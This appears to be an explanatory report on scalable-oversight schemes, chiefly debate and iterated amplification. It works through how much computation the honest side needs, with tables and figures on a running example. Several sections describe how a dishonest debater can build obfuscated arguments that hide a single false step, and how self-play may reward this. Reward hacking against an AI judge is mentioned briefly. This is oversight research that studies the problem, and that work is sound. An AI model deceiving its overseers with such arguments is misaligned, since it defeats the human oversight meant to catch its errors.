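Suppose that checking the whole debate in the prime-counting game takes a circuit of a billion gates. The judge would read 33 bits instead of following 100 halvings. Alice would still need her exact counts, at about 10¹⁵ steps each, and would also have to write out a billion gate values, so the honest side would do slightly more work than before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open both the case where the debaters have limited computation and the case where the judge is a large model whose workings the debaters cannot use.

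These gains may be hard to combine with a limit on the honest side's work. Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol for debaters with limited computation, removes the original game's direct counterarguments. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether researchers can restore them, and perhaps add cross-examination, without losing the protocol's protection against obfuscated arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the honest side's computing time in their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate, but this also restricts the guarantee to a narrower class of problems than PSPACE.

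## What the honest overseer must compute in amplification

In the original debate game, the honest side may have to repeat work of order T for every question. Iterated amplification, proposed in the same year, moves most of that work into training. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei designed it for tasks "beyond human scale" (*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, 2018). One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, where a person's judgement may be poor and the real outcome takes ten years to observe.

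In amplification, the honest side is the human overseer and the copies of the model that help with an answer, and there is no opponent. The honest side's computation depends mainly on how many model calls it makes to produce each answer used for training.

### One turn of the cycle

Christiano and colleagues call the human H and the model X. H receives a question, asks copies of X a fixed number of subquestions, one after another, and then answers. For the transit system, H might ask which design costs less, which serves more people and what could go wrong with each, and then decide how much each consideration should count. Training adjusts X to predict H's final answer from the original question alone.

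At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then rely on X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, X learns the new answers, and the process continues. If it works, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H.

Because human time is scarce, a second model, H′, learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies. H′ then produces the training answers for X, and H supplies only enough examples to keep H′ accurate. After training, X answers a question in a single call, without splitting it into subquestions.

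### The count on the running example

Suppose first that nobody trains a model between levels. The overseer hands each of the 99 subclaims to an assistant, who splits it again, and so on. The full tree of consultations needs 970,299 bottom-level answers and 9,901 steps of splitting and combining. This again takes the direct computation T, and the next question takes just as much.

Distillation is training a model to reproduce the output of a system that uses more computation. In the running example, X first learns from human examples to judge bottom-level claims. In round one, the overseer judges claims one level up, and each training answer takes 99 calls to that model. Each answer then takes 99 calls to the round-one model in round two, and 99 calls to the round-two model in round three. In general, each training answer takes q calls in every round, and there are d rounds.

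If each round needs N training answers, the three rounds take q × d × N calls in total. The table uses an N of one million and leaves out the splitting and combining.

| | Calls to train | Calls per question afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree, three levels | none | 970,299 |
| Distillation, three levels | 297 million | 1 |
| Full tree, four levels | none | 96 million |
| Distillation, four levels | 396 million | 1 |

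With three levels, distillation takes less computation once the model has answered about 306 questions, and with four levels, after about four questions. The overseer's computation grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially, as long as N doesn't grow sharply from round to round.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five small algorithmic tasks, with problem sizes rising from 8 to 64. A hand-written program took the role of H and did the splitting. X was a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models.

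| Task | What X had to answer | How H split the question | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after k identical shuffles | Shuffle k/2 times, then k/2 again | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of one variable | Evaluate the two variables that define it | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label on a point's part of a network | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
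| Shortest path | The distance between two points | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs matching a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |

In wildcard search, a pattern with six blanks matches 64 inputs. Expanding the full tree would require looking up all 64, but producing a training answer takes only two calls to X, one for each way of filling the first blank.

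Amplification learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary supervised learning, in which X trained on the correct answers. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed only the thousands of queries in the table and no correct answers to the full questions.

Amplification also took about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. Producing a training answer took between 3 and 10 calls to each of X and H′, and training used each answer about ten times, so producing the answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them. By the same rough count, 99 calls per answer would raise the total to about 11 times that of supervised learning. With computing supply growing fivefold a year, that increase would delay a developer by about 18 months if it applied to all of the developer's work,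 and by less than one month if it applied to 1 per cent. Sharing work between subquestions could reduce the computation needed. In the experiments, X processed the background material once and reused the result for many questions, which made training about ten times faster.

These computational requirements are encouraging, but they come from tasks with a known, exact way to break them into subtasks. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

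### What each trained model has to absorb

Distillation saves computation only if a model can learn to do in one call what the overseer did in 99 calls. Hubinger's conclusion about amplification depends on the model being able to do this. Hubinger also notes that the model would match the full tree of people only in the limit of infinite data, model size and training time.

Counting primes shows how compression can fail. An overseer can count the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ by asking for the count in each half of the range and adding the two, so each training answer needs two calls, and 100 rounds cover the whole range. But the last model would have to give an exact count in one call, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2⁵⁰ steps. Training must therefore stall at some round unless it produces a far better method, even if every training answer up to then was correct.

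In the running example, the round-one model must determine from a claim and its background material whether most of 99 subclaims hold, without checking each one. It may be able to do this if sound claims have recognisable features. Christiano and colleagues expect trained models to find such shortcuts, because treating a problem as a whole can take much less work than solving its pieces separately.

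*LoOPSD* (2026) tests a related cycle that builds a stronger teacher out of the current language model, trains the model to match it and then repeats both steps. After six rounds, a small model with a tight limit on its reasoning length scored 50.87 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, against 26.38 per cent for self-training without the stronger teacher. Later rounds improved on the first. This supports the idea of repeated distillation, but the teacher was a modified model, not a person with assistants, and the rounds did not move on to questions that earlier models could not answer.

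### Errors that pass from round to round

In the 2018 experiments, X was always less accurate than the combined system it imitated. The combined system was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than X was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several subanswers to be correct at once.

How quickly X's errors add up depends on how the subanswers are combined. If a claim holds only when all 99 subclaims do, and X has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging each, the overseer gets a true claim right only 37 per cent of the time. A majority vote is much less sensitive to random errors. If 66 of the 99 subclaims hold and X misjudges 10 per cent at random, the overseer almost never gets the wrong result. But the result flips if X judges 17 of the true subclaims false and makes no errors in the other direction.

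Repeated sampling can remove random errors cheaply. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks. The solution takes just over a million moves. They gave each move to a separate call and sampled answers until one led by three votes, and the system made no mistakes. If each call is right with probability p and a step requires a lead of k votes, the chance that all s steps are right is at least

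(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

The necessary k grows only with the logarithm of s. If each of the 970,299 bottom-level answers in the running example has a 1 per cent chance of error, requiring a lead of four votes gives a 99 per cent chance that all are right and takes about four million calls. Correcting random errors therefore multiplies the calls for the full tree by about four, which is a small factor compared with the number of calls the tree already needs.

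Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step and repeated calls do not tend to make the same mistakes. In two test runs of 10,000 steps, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that failed both times, although one step in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. Amplification is more prone to shared mistakes. If round one teaches X a wrong answer, every copy of X is likely to give it in round two, and more votes will not help. The Hanoi experiment had no distillation, so it did not test this risk.

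Deeper recursion can also cause new kinds of error. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports a test of language models that call themselves on parts of a task. With a second level of calls, one model supplied physical constants from memory instead of searching the text as it was supposed to. Another spent 741 seconds on one question and never gave its answer in the required form. But avoiding depth would sacrifice much of the benefit of recursion. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion to a fixed depth gives a language model no advantage over working in a single context, while unlimited depth gives it exponentially more computational power.

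### Whether anyone can find the split

Christiano and colleagues say their key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. Even if ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, X still has something to learn from them. But even a small gain is not guaranteed. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to compare two losses: the accuracy an AI loses as its working material gets longer, and the accuracy lost each time one AI hands work to another. Splitting a task helps only when it reduces the first loss by more than it increases the second.

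Some questions also have too many possible subquestions. In an example from Irving and colleagues, debate can settle where to go on holiday in two moves, whereas an amplification tree that compares places in pairs needs about ten levels for 1,000 places. Debate can work even when no human could think of the subquestions that would expose a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues suggest giving amplification the same advantage by training the questioner to expose the answerer's wrong answers.

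In experiments, current language models have split tasks into parts that leave out the main problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI divided questions into parts, and people answered the parts it was unsure of. When the question was whether an AI assistant in a conversation was being deceptive, the subquestions covered the topic of the conversation but not the deception, and every such item was answered incorrectly. For some logic puzzles, the AI translated each statement into formal logic but made no subtask for solving the puzzle.

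Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a revised version in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, as part of a study with 416 raters. Majority answers from groups of three were right 64.5 per cent of the time with the method and 62.5 per cent without it. But on questions that the AI alone got wrong, where amplification needs the overseer to do better than the model, the groups were right 21.8 per cent of the time with the method and 36.2 per cent without it. On one dataset, the AI had already filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish cause and effect. The AI also chose how to split the questions, whereas in amplification H does this, at least at first. Still, the result is a reason not to hand the splitting to the model too early.

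The first split seems especially important. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) reports that models often recover from a bad first split, but that its quality still affects overall performance. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) proposes a partial safeguard that requires the model delegating a subtask to write down what would count as success before the work begins. This makes it harder to excuse a poor subanswer afterwards, but it does not add subtasks that the split left out.

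### Helping a person evaluate instead of answer

In recursive reward modelling, earlier AI systems help a person judge a newer system's work. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give the example of training an AI to write a fantasy novel, with assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters. They regard the method as a form of iterated amplification, and the number of calls is counted the same way. If each evaluation is split into 99 parts over three levels, one evaluation takes 99 calls to the previous assistant when the intermediate assistants are trained, and 970,299 when they are not. The count excludes the new system's search for good work, which may need a great many trials, though a model that predicts the person's evaluations can score most of them. The parts must also cover everything that matters,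 because the new system may do anything with an aspect that nobody evaluates. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow from one system to the next.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies weak-to-strong supervision by training strong models on weaker models' labels. No party argues for an answer in this kind of supervision, so the requirement of honest-side efficiency does not arise in this form.

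### How a failure would show

If the round-one model cannot reproduce the answers it was trained on, the overseer can bypass it by splitting each subclaim once more. A round-two training answer then takes 9,801 calls instead of 99. If the round-two model also fails, a round-three answer takes 970,299 calls. So if the number of calls per training answer rises with task difficulty, that is a sign that distillation has stopped saving work.

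Developers can look for earlier signs by comparing X with the combined system at each level, as Christiano and colleagues did. If X stays well behind the combined system no matter how many answers it trains on, the level is probably too hard to compress. If the combined system does no better than X alone, the splits are not helping. For hard questions with no known answers, developers could run the full tree on a small sample and compare the results with X's. This would take about a million calls per question, or four million with voting, which is practical for a few questions. The comparison would reveal errors from distillation, but it would miss bad splits because the full tree uses the same ones. Some of those splits may contain a flaw that neither the overseer nor the model can feasibly find.

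## When refuting a lie costs more than telling it

When amplification produces a split with a flaw that nobody can find, the flaw is accidental, because no party gains from it. In debate, training can reward a dishonest debater for making such splits on purpose. The amount of computation the honest side needs therefore depends on its opponent as well as on the question, and a strategy that is feasible against a careless liar may be infeasible against one who builds an argument that is hard to check.

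### From harder to more expensive

Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The meaning of this claim depends on how much computation the debaters have. If they have unlimited computation, it only requires that every lie has a refutation, since the honest side will find it. If both have the same limited computation, it requires that whenever a debater can construct a lie within that limit, its opponent can refute the lie within the same limit. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* reads the claim this way, with "harder" meaning harder in the sense of computational complexity.

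In some games, lying takes more work than telling the truth. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal one pixel. If the honest player points to the cat's green eye, the liar has to call it something else, perhaps a blade of grass in front of a dog. But then there should be more green above or below it, and the liar has to explain why there isn't. The liar must keep inventing details that fit the picture, while the honest player only has to look at it. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult.

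They also warned that a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies the opponent cannot refute. Their remedy was to use the same network for both debaters. This gives them equal computation, but it doesn't help if refuting a particular lie takes more computation than telling it.

### The physics debates

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) continued the experiments with human debaters that had led to cross-examination. People argued about physics questions before judges who knew less physics. To find judges who could reason well but could not solve the problems themselves, the team accepted only candidates who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

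Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them. Some evaded questions, so the team required debaters to state a set of definite claims and face objections to them. Others won by being overconfident. If the honest side gives a claim a 98 per cent chance of being true and the liar gives it 99.99 per cent, the liar looks better 98 times out of 100. The team therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities instead of counting wins.

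No rule change stopped obfuscated arguments, which are large arguments for false conclusions in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct one for every physics question they were studying, including questions about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every step. Even at the first few splits, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

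To build such an argument, the liar picks a relevant-sounding subclaim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The liar asserts the subclaim, argues that it supports the answer, and defends both claims the same way.

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Suppose the liar wants to defend a false claim F. The liar chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

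1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true. (In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false.) The liar can split either part again by introducing another statement like A. After 20 rounds of splitting every part, the argument has about a million bottom-level claims, exactly one of which is false.

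The liar needs only one new statement for each round actually debated, or 20 in all. The honest debater could trace the error to the bottom of the argument by working out whether each of those 20 statements is true. The liar's strategy works when the statements are too hard for either debater to settle.

### Why it is not enough to say that a flaw exists

The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, so it can truthfully say that there must be an error somewhere in the argument. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument that is also long and depends on every step. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument and two debaters who disagree about how likely it is to contain a flaw.

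Checking a few steps does little to help a judge tell a sound argument from one with a single false claim. Suppose the judge examines 100 random bottom-level claims out of 970,299 and finds nothing wrong. A sound argument always passes this test, and one with a single false claim passes it 99.99 per cent of the time. A judge who began at even odds would now be about 50.003 per cent confident that the argument was sound.

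A judge could instead require every step to be extremely reliable, but the steps in honest arguments rarely are. If each of the 970,299 claims independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all hold is only 38 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion, the judge would need an error rate of about one in 19 million per claim.

The physics arguments had this problem at a much smaller size. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each had around 30 steps before it was half finished. At the bottom level, the largest gap between the two debaters' probabilities was about 100 per cent against 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

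The honest side might try to start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is suspicious. In the comments on *Debate update*, Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would always work. An expert who has worked on many physics problems may distrust an approach because it feels likely to get messy, and may be right without having a step-by-step argument that would persuade a judge.

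Irving and colleagues had suggested letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. They thought this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". In an obfuscated argument, however, the honest side usually already knows that the conclusion is false. It needs to find where the error is, and the liar's activations do not contain that information.

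### Factoring a number

In the standard mathematical example, a computer can quickly determine whether a large number is prime, but nobody knows a fast way to factor one that isn't. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a debate about a number x that is the product of two large, randomly chosen primes.

Alice falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none contains a factor of x. Bob runs the Miller-Rabin test, a fast primality test, and learns that x has factors. But at most two of Alice's intervals contain a factor, and Bob has to choose an interval to dispute. If he chooses wrongly, Alice's claim about it is true and he loses. If he happens to choose correctly, she divides that interval again and he faces the same problem.

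The table shows roughly how much computation is needed when x is 2,048 bits long, a common size in cryptography, and Alice halves the range each time. The figures leave out constant factors and are based on a billion steps a second. The last row uses a common cryptographic estimate for the best known factoring methods.

| Task | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Alice names 2,048 midpoints | about 4 million | 4 milliseconds |
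| Bob learns that x is not prime | about 9 billion | 9 seconds |
| Bob finds an interval that contains a factor | about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³ | about 10¹⁷ years |

Bob therefore has enough compute to find the right answer but not to win the debate. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, but her strategy doesn't require her to.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this lie to succeed in practice. The proof that the primality test works is short enough to check in full, and the honest side might persuade a judge that searching for factors is a far harder way to settle the question. The example proves that refuting a lie can take far more computation than telling it, but not that this is usually true of realistic lies.

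*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to respond. He multiplies two primes of his own, shows the result to a fresh copy of Alice and asks which intervals contain factors. If she claims to know and gets it wrong, he can reveal the primes and prove that she was bluffing. A commenter pointed out that Alice could say she doesn't know. A respondent conceded that the protocol has no way to show that the two problems are equally hard, so failing to answer one may not count against her on the other. The method also requires Bob to create problems with known solutions, which is not always possible. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input, it is hard to produce even one puzzle together with its solution.

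### One false claim among 970,299

Suppose that in the running example a claim holds only if all 99 of its subclaims hold, rather than a majority of them. The AI's report is then wrong if a single bottom-level claim is false. The liar answers "true" to each of the 297 subclaims that come up in a debate, without needing to check any of them. An honest debater defending a true report would give the same answers.

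If the honest opponent does not know where the false claim is, it can choose a branch at random at each level, but it will then reach the false claim only about once in a million debates. To be sure of finding it, the opponent may have to predict the judge's verdict on all 970,299 bottom-level claims.

| Levels of splitting | Answers the liar gives | Claims the honest side may have to check | Checks per answer |
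|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 1 |
| 2 | 198 | 9,801 | about 50 |
| 3 | 297 | 970,299 | 3,267 |
| 4 | 396 | 96,059,601 | about 243,000 |

Each extra level requires 99 more answers from the liar and multiplies the honest side's search by 99. The liar must also think of splits that hide the error, which the table leaves out. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that uses human judgement only as a black box needs a search of this order, unless the claim can be split in a less fragile way.

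This greatly reduces what debate can decide. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computation, people can essentially trust only the conclusions that debater can verify. Limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, a version of NP in which the checking algorithm may use randomness. Barnes and Christiano add that if the honest side has enough computation to check every step, an elaborate debate is unnecessary, because both debaters can write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human can look for errors.

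### What self-play rewards

Self-play rewards whatever arguments win with the computation the debaters have, rather than rewarding honesty directly. If obfuscated arguments win, a model that produces one by chance will be trained to produce more. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls obfuscation a likely "attractor state" in some settings, since human debaters began using it without being asked.

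If the honest side picked branches at random in the three-level example, a training run of 100,000 debates would have only about a 10 per cent chance of catching the liar even once. If the judge also made a random mistake in 1 per cent of those debates, the liar would lose about 1,000 of them through the judge's errors and, on average, 0.1 because the honest side found the flaw, so training would have almost nothing to learn from. With two levels, the same run would catch the liar about ten times. Barnes and Christiano similarly suggest that debate may let people verify arguments too large to understand unaided, but that the arguments may still have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

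Changing the burden of proof only replaces one problem with another. If the judge requires the attacker to identify a false step, liars with long arguments will nearly always win. If the judge accepts an unsupported claim that a false step exists, obfuscated arguments fail, but so does every true argument of the same length. Debaters would then learn to avoid long arguments, even correct ones.

### How often this would happen in practice

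The physics debates are the best evidence that the problem extends beyond cryptography. Barnes and Christiano also give a general reason to expect it. An expert can often be justifiably 90 per cent confident in an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert relies on concepts and experience that the layperson lacks, and these may not help find an error in an argument built from simpler steps. The same could easily be true of a language model that has learned shortcuts from its training data. People have also accepted some incorrect mathematical proofs for years, although experts were free to look for the mistakes.

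This evidence is limited. Barnes told a commenter that the team had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. It was less clear that obfuscation helped the liar in debates without a fixed structure, where easier tricks such as ambiguity and changing the subject were already available. Barnes added that AI systems might be better at obfuscation than people are.

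To obfuscate, the liar must also spread the chance of error thinly over many steps without letting them contradict one another. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suspected that this is often difficult, and that researchers might learn to recognise when it is possible. A reply distinguished the factoring example from a milder and more common problem. When the task is to find the best option of some kind, Alice may offer the best she has found so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. In most such cases, Bob can win if he has more computation, so a developer can vary the budgets and see whether the answer changes. Factoring is unusual because a search reveals almost nothing until it finds a factor.

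Experiments with trained models have been fairly encouraging. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that debate training made judges more accurate, after earlier attempts had produced no significant gain. According to the paper, accuracy should keep improving only as long as models get better at refuting arguments as well as making them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained directly on an AI judge's scores for mathematics problems kept scoring higher even after its real accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. Training with debate reduced this problem.

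None of these experiments tests long arguments very hard. *When does debate help a weak judge?* compared full debates on code, logic and mathematics with a shorter version in which the judge saw only a solution and a critic's opening speech. The later rebuttals brought no benefit. If a single criticism settles most disputes, the experiment reveals little about lies that are hard to locate after many rounds. It is reasonable to expect the honest side to do well on tasks where one good criticism exposes an error, but much less safe to expect this on long chains of reasoning where every step must hold.

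### Absolute and relative limits

An absolute bound limits how much computation the honest side needs to win, no matter how much its opponent uses. Doubly-efficient debate sets such a bound at T, the number of steps needed to do the computation directly, times a logarithmic factor. If that factor is the base-two logarithm of T, the honest side needs at most about 19 million steps in the running example.

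A relative bound limits the honest side's computation in terms of its opponent's. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* adopts this standard and aims for an honest side that needs not much more computation than its opponent. If the liar uses 1,000 steps and the bound is a factor of ten, the honest side needs at most 10,000 steps, even when T is close to a million.

A scheme can meet one standard and fail the other. In the three-level example above, checking every claim takes fewer than a million steps, so the absolute bound is adequate for a developer who can run a million. The honest side still needs over 3,000 checks for each answer the liar gives, which is a very poor relative bound. Conversely, a factor of two is an excellent relative bound, but it guarantees little if the opponent has a thousand times the honest side's computation.

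During training, the developer runs both debaters and can limit how much computation each one uses, so a relative bound may be enough. An absolute bound matters more when the checker has far less computation than the system whose work is being checked.

A relative factor above one is also hard to compensate for in practice, because in the original game the developer does not know in advance which debater will be honest. If refuting a lie takes ten times as much computation as telling it, the developer can give both debaters ten times as much, but the liar can then use the extra computation to build a larger argument. The extra computation helps only if the rules give it to a fixed role, as prover-estimator debate does with the debater who assesses the other's subclaims.

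## Bounding the honest cost with a written-out computation

A debater that has worked through every step of an argument can find any flaw in it, even one a liar has carefully hidden. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built their 2023 protocols for doubly-efficient debate on this fact. They were the first to include the honest side's running time in the definition of a debate protocol. The resulting bound on that time depends on the length of the disputed computation, not on the opponent's computing power.

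The term "doubly-efficient" comes from research on delegated computing, where a weak computer hands a task to an untrusted server and checks the result in much less time than the task took. The server's work has to stay practical too, because the server must both do the task and prove that it did so correctly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that Canetti and colleagues studied a version with competing servers in 2013.

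### A time limit in the definition

A debate protocol consists of three programs. A argues that the answer to a question x is "yes", B argues that it is "no", and V applies the judge's rules. The definition limits the running time of A and B to P, and also limits V's running time and the number of human judgements V requests. Completeness requires that V accept a correct "yes" with probability at least c (above one half) when A debates any opponent B′. Soundness requires that V accept an incorrect "yes" with probability at most s (below one half) when B debates any opponent A′.

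The opponents A′ and B′ may run for any length of time, so P limits only the honest side. The protocol also fixes A and B before the opponent appears, so one honest strategy has to work against every possible liar. If people always give the same answer to the same question, c is 1 and s is 0, and the honest side never loses.

The 2018 game put no limit on P's running time, but a doubly-efficient protocol requires P to run in time polynomial in the length of the question. The judge's running time may grow only in proportion to the length of the question and of each query to a human.

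Chen and colleagues, who study protocols with a single prover, object that debate assumes two equally capable models. The definition addresses part of this objection, since an honest debater that can carry out P steps wins even against a far more powerful opponent. The definition does not ensure that either model will be honest.

### Finding the disputed step

Suppose a program that can consult human judgement answers the question in T steps, using S bits of memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a protocol exists with these costs, leaving out constant factors:

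- honest side's time: T log T
- judge's time: S log T
- judge queries: a fixed number, however large T is

The protocol uses the same repeated halving as the proof that the 2018 game covers PSPACE, but on a computation short enough for the debaters to run. In the running example, the program goes through the 970,299 bottom-level claims in order and keeps a tally of votes at each of the three levels. At any moment, it has to remember only its place in the list and three tallies, which takes about 41 bits. The debate then runs as follows:

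1. The defender states what the place and tallies should be halfway through, after claim 485,149.
2. The opponent says which half contains an error.
3. The defender states the midpoint of that half, and the two continue until a single step remains, after about 20 halvings.
4. The judge checks that the 20 or so statements make sense and then checks the one remaining step. This might mean asking a person whether a survey question had neutral wording.

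The honest defender runs the program once, keeps a record and reads each midpoint from it. The honest opponent can rerun the disputed part in each round. That takes T steps in the first round, T/2 in the second and T/4 in the third, so the total is less than 2T, or about 1.9 million steps. Neither debater has to search a tree of possible replies, because the correct midpoint is the same whatever the other side says.

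The logarithm comes from keeping track of a position among T steps, which takes about log₂ T bits, so simulating each step takes roughly that many operations. With T = 970,299, T log₂ T is about 19 million. Most of these operations are trivial, and most of the compute goes to predicting what a person would say about each bottom-level claim. The defender makes 970,299 such predictions, which would take about 11 days of model time at one second each.

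The judge's time in this protocol depends on S, which can be large. A program that checks a contract might need to store every defined term and obligation so far, and the judge would have to read that whole memory about 20 times. In a second protocol, the defender writes out every step in advance, so the judge reads only the disputed step and the earlier entries it relies on. The honest side's bound is still T log T, but the judge's time no longer depends on S.

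Both debaters must also run after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running the debate without human judges whenever someone uses the system, and trusting the defender's answer unless the opponent finds a mistake. In the running example, this adds nearly two million predictions to every answer, even if the opponent checks each entry only once. The scheme therefore affects performance competitiveness as well as the cost of training.

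### Why obfuscated arguments fail

An obfuscated argument works because the liar can choose subclaims that neither side can settle. In doubly-efficient debate, the program determines the steps before the debate starts. Each step is either a mechanical operation or a question that a person could answer, and the theorem assumes that the debaters can predict that answer. A false conclusion therefore requires at least one wrong entry that the honest side can recognise. If a single false claim among the 970,299 would make the AI's report wrong, the honest opponent finds it by checking them all.

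*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes this approach as "doing away with recursion entirely". An honest debater can take part in the halving protocol only if it has already worked through the whole computation, even though the protocol narrows the dispute in stages. For an AI that writes software, the paper compares this to documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Ordinary code review takes much less effort because the reviewer and the programmer discuss only the parts that look doubtful.

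In slides from a 2024 conference talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed obfuscated arguments as future work. Their protocols protect the honest side when it can write the argument out in full, but the problem remains for arguments too long to write out.

### What happens when predictions are wrong

The basic theorem assumes perfect predictions. If the defender mispredicts even one of the 970,299 answers, the opponent can point to that entry, and the judge will rule against the defender even if the majority votes would have come out the same. With an error rate of one in a million, the defender would make at least one mistake in about 62 per cent of debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could work with predictions that are only approximately right.

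One version of the scheme allows for people who disagree with one another. The defender states how likely a person is to answer "yes" at each step, and the judge asks a sample of people about the step in dispute. The bounds on the honest side's time and on the judge's queries then both grow by a factor of K², where K measures how much small shifts in people's answers can change the final result.

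K is small if the question is what share of a population agrees with something, and very large if the question is whether an odd number of people agree. Even when K is about 1, the constants in the proof imply that settling one disputed step takes a sample of about 20 million human answers. A fixed number of judgements is therefore not necessarily a small number, although a practical version might need far fewer than the proof implies.

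### When the checkable version is too long

T counts the steps in a derivation that a person could check, not the steps in the model's shortcut. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raises the possibility that T is comparable to the size of a language model's training dataset. If T were a trillion, T log₂ T would be about 40 trillion. The theorem would still be true, but no developer would run a computation that large to justify an answer the model reached in 1,000 steps.

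T also becomes very large when the derivation is a full tree of subclaims, because it then equals qᵈ. The table shows how the honest side's work grows with the number of levels in the running example.

| Levels of splitting | Human answers the defender predicts (T) | T log₂ T | Halvings the judge follows | Human judgements if people always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | about 660 | 7 | 1 |
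| 2 | 9,801 | about 130,000 | 14 | 1 |
| 3 | 970,299 | about 19 million | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 96,059,601 | about 2.5 billion | 27 | 1 |

Li and colleagues call a running time of order qᵈ infeasible in most cases. A developer might pay for a million predictions to check one important report, but training would require that many in every debate. A fourth level would increase the defender's model time from 11 days to about three years. Running the predictions in parallel would give an answer sooner but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

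Such a tree can still satisfy the definition of doubly-efficient debate. Li and colleagues usually take the depth to grow with the logarithm of the question's length n. If the width is 99 and the depth is log₂ n, then T is about n to the power 6.6, which is polynomial. For n = 1,000, that is nearly 10²⁰ steps. Someone assessing a scheme therefore needs an estimate of T for their task, because knowing that the honest side runs in polynomial time tells them little about how many steps it takes.

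*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores whether recursion could shorten the work. Suppose the AI's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could check. Writing everything out takes a million steps. The defender could instead write out the original 1,000 steps and expand only one, chosen by the opponent, for a total of about 2,000.

This works only if the opponent knows which step to choose. Against an obfuscated argument, the honest opponent has to expand all 1,000, which again takes a million steps. Later protocols for decompositions too large to write out avoid this problem by restricting how a claim may depend on its subclaims.

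### Justifying a solution and finding one

In the basic theorem, the debaters already have a program to follow. Often, however, the AI has to come up with something itself, such as a research plan or a mathematical proof. For these tasks, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same protocols to debate whether a proposed solution passes a check that takes T steps. T does not include the work of finding the solution.

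An AI can show that a 2,048-bit number is not prime by naming two factors. Multiplying them to check the claim takes about 4 million steps, while finding them takes about 5 × 10³³ steps by the earlier estimate.

The bound is more useful for attacking a bad solution, because the honest opponent only has to run the check on that solution and doesn't have to find a better one. But an AI that fails to find a solution has nothing to defend, even if one exists. When the opponent wins, the judge learns only that this solution failed, and a different one may still work. A successful defence doesn't show that a plan is the best available unless the check also rules out the alternatives.

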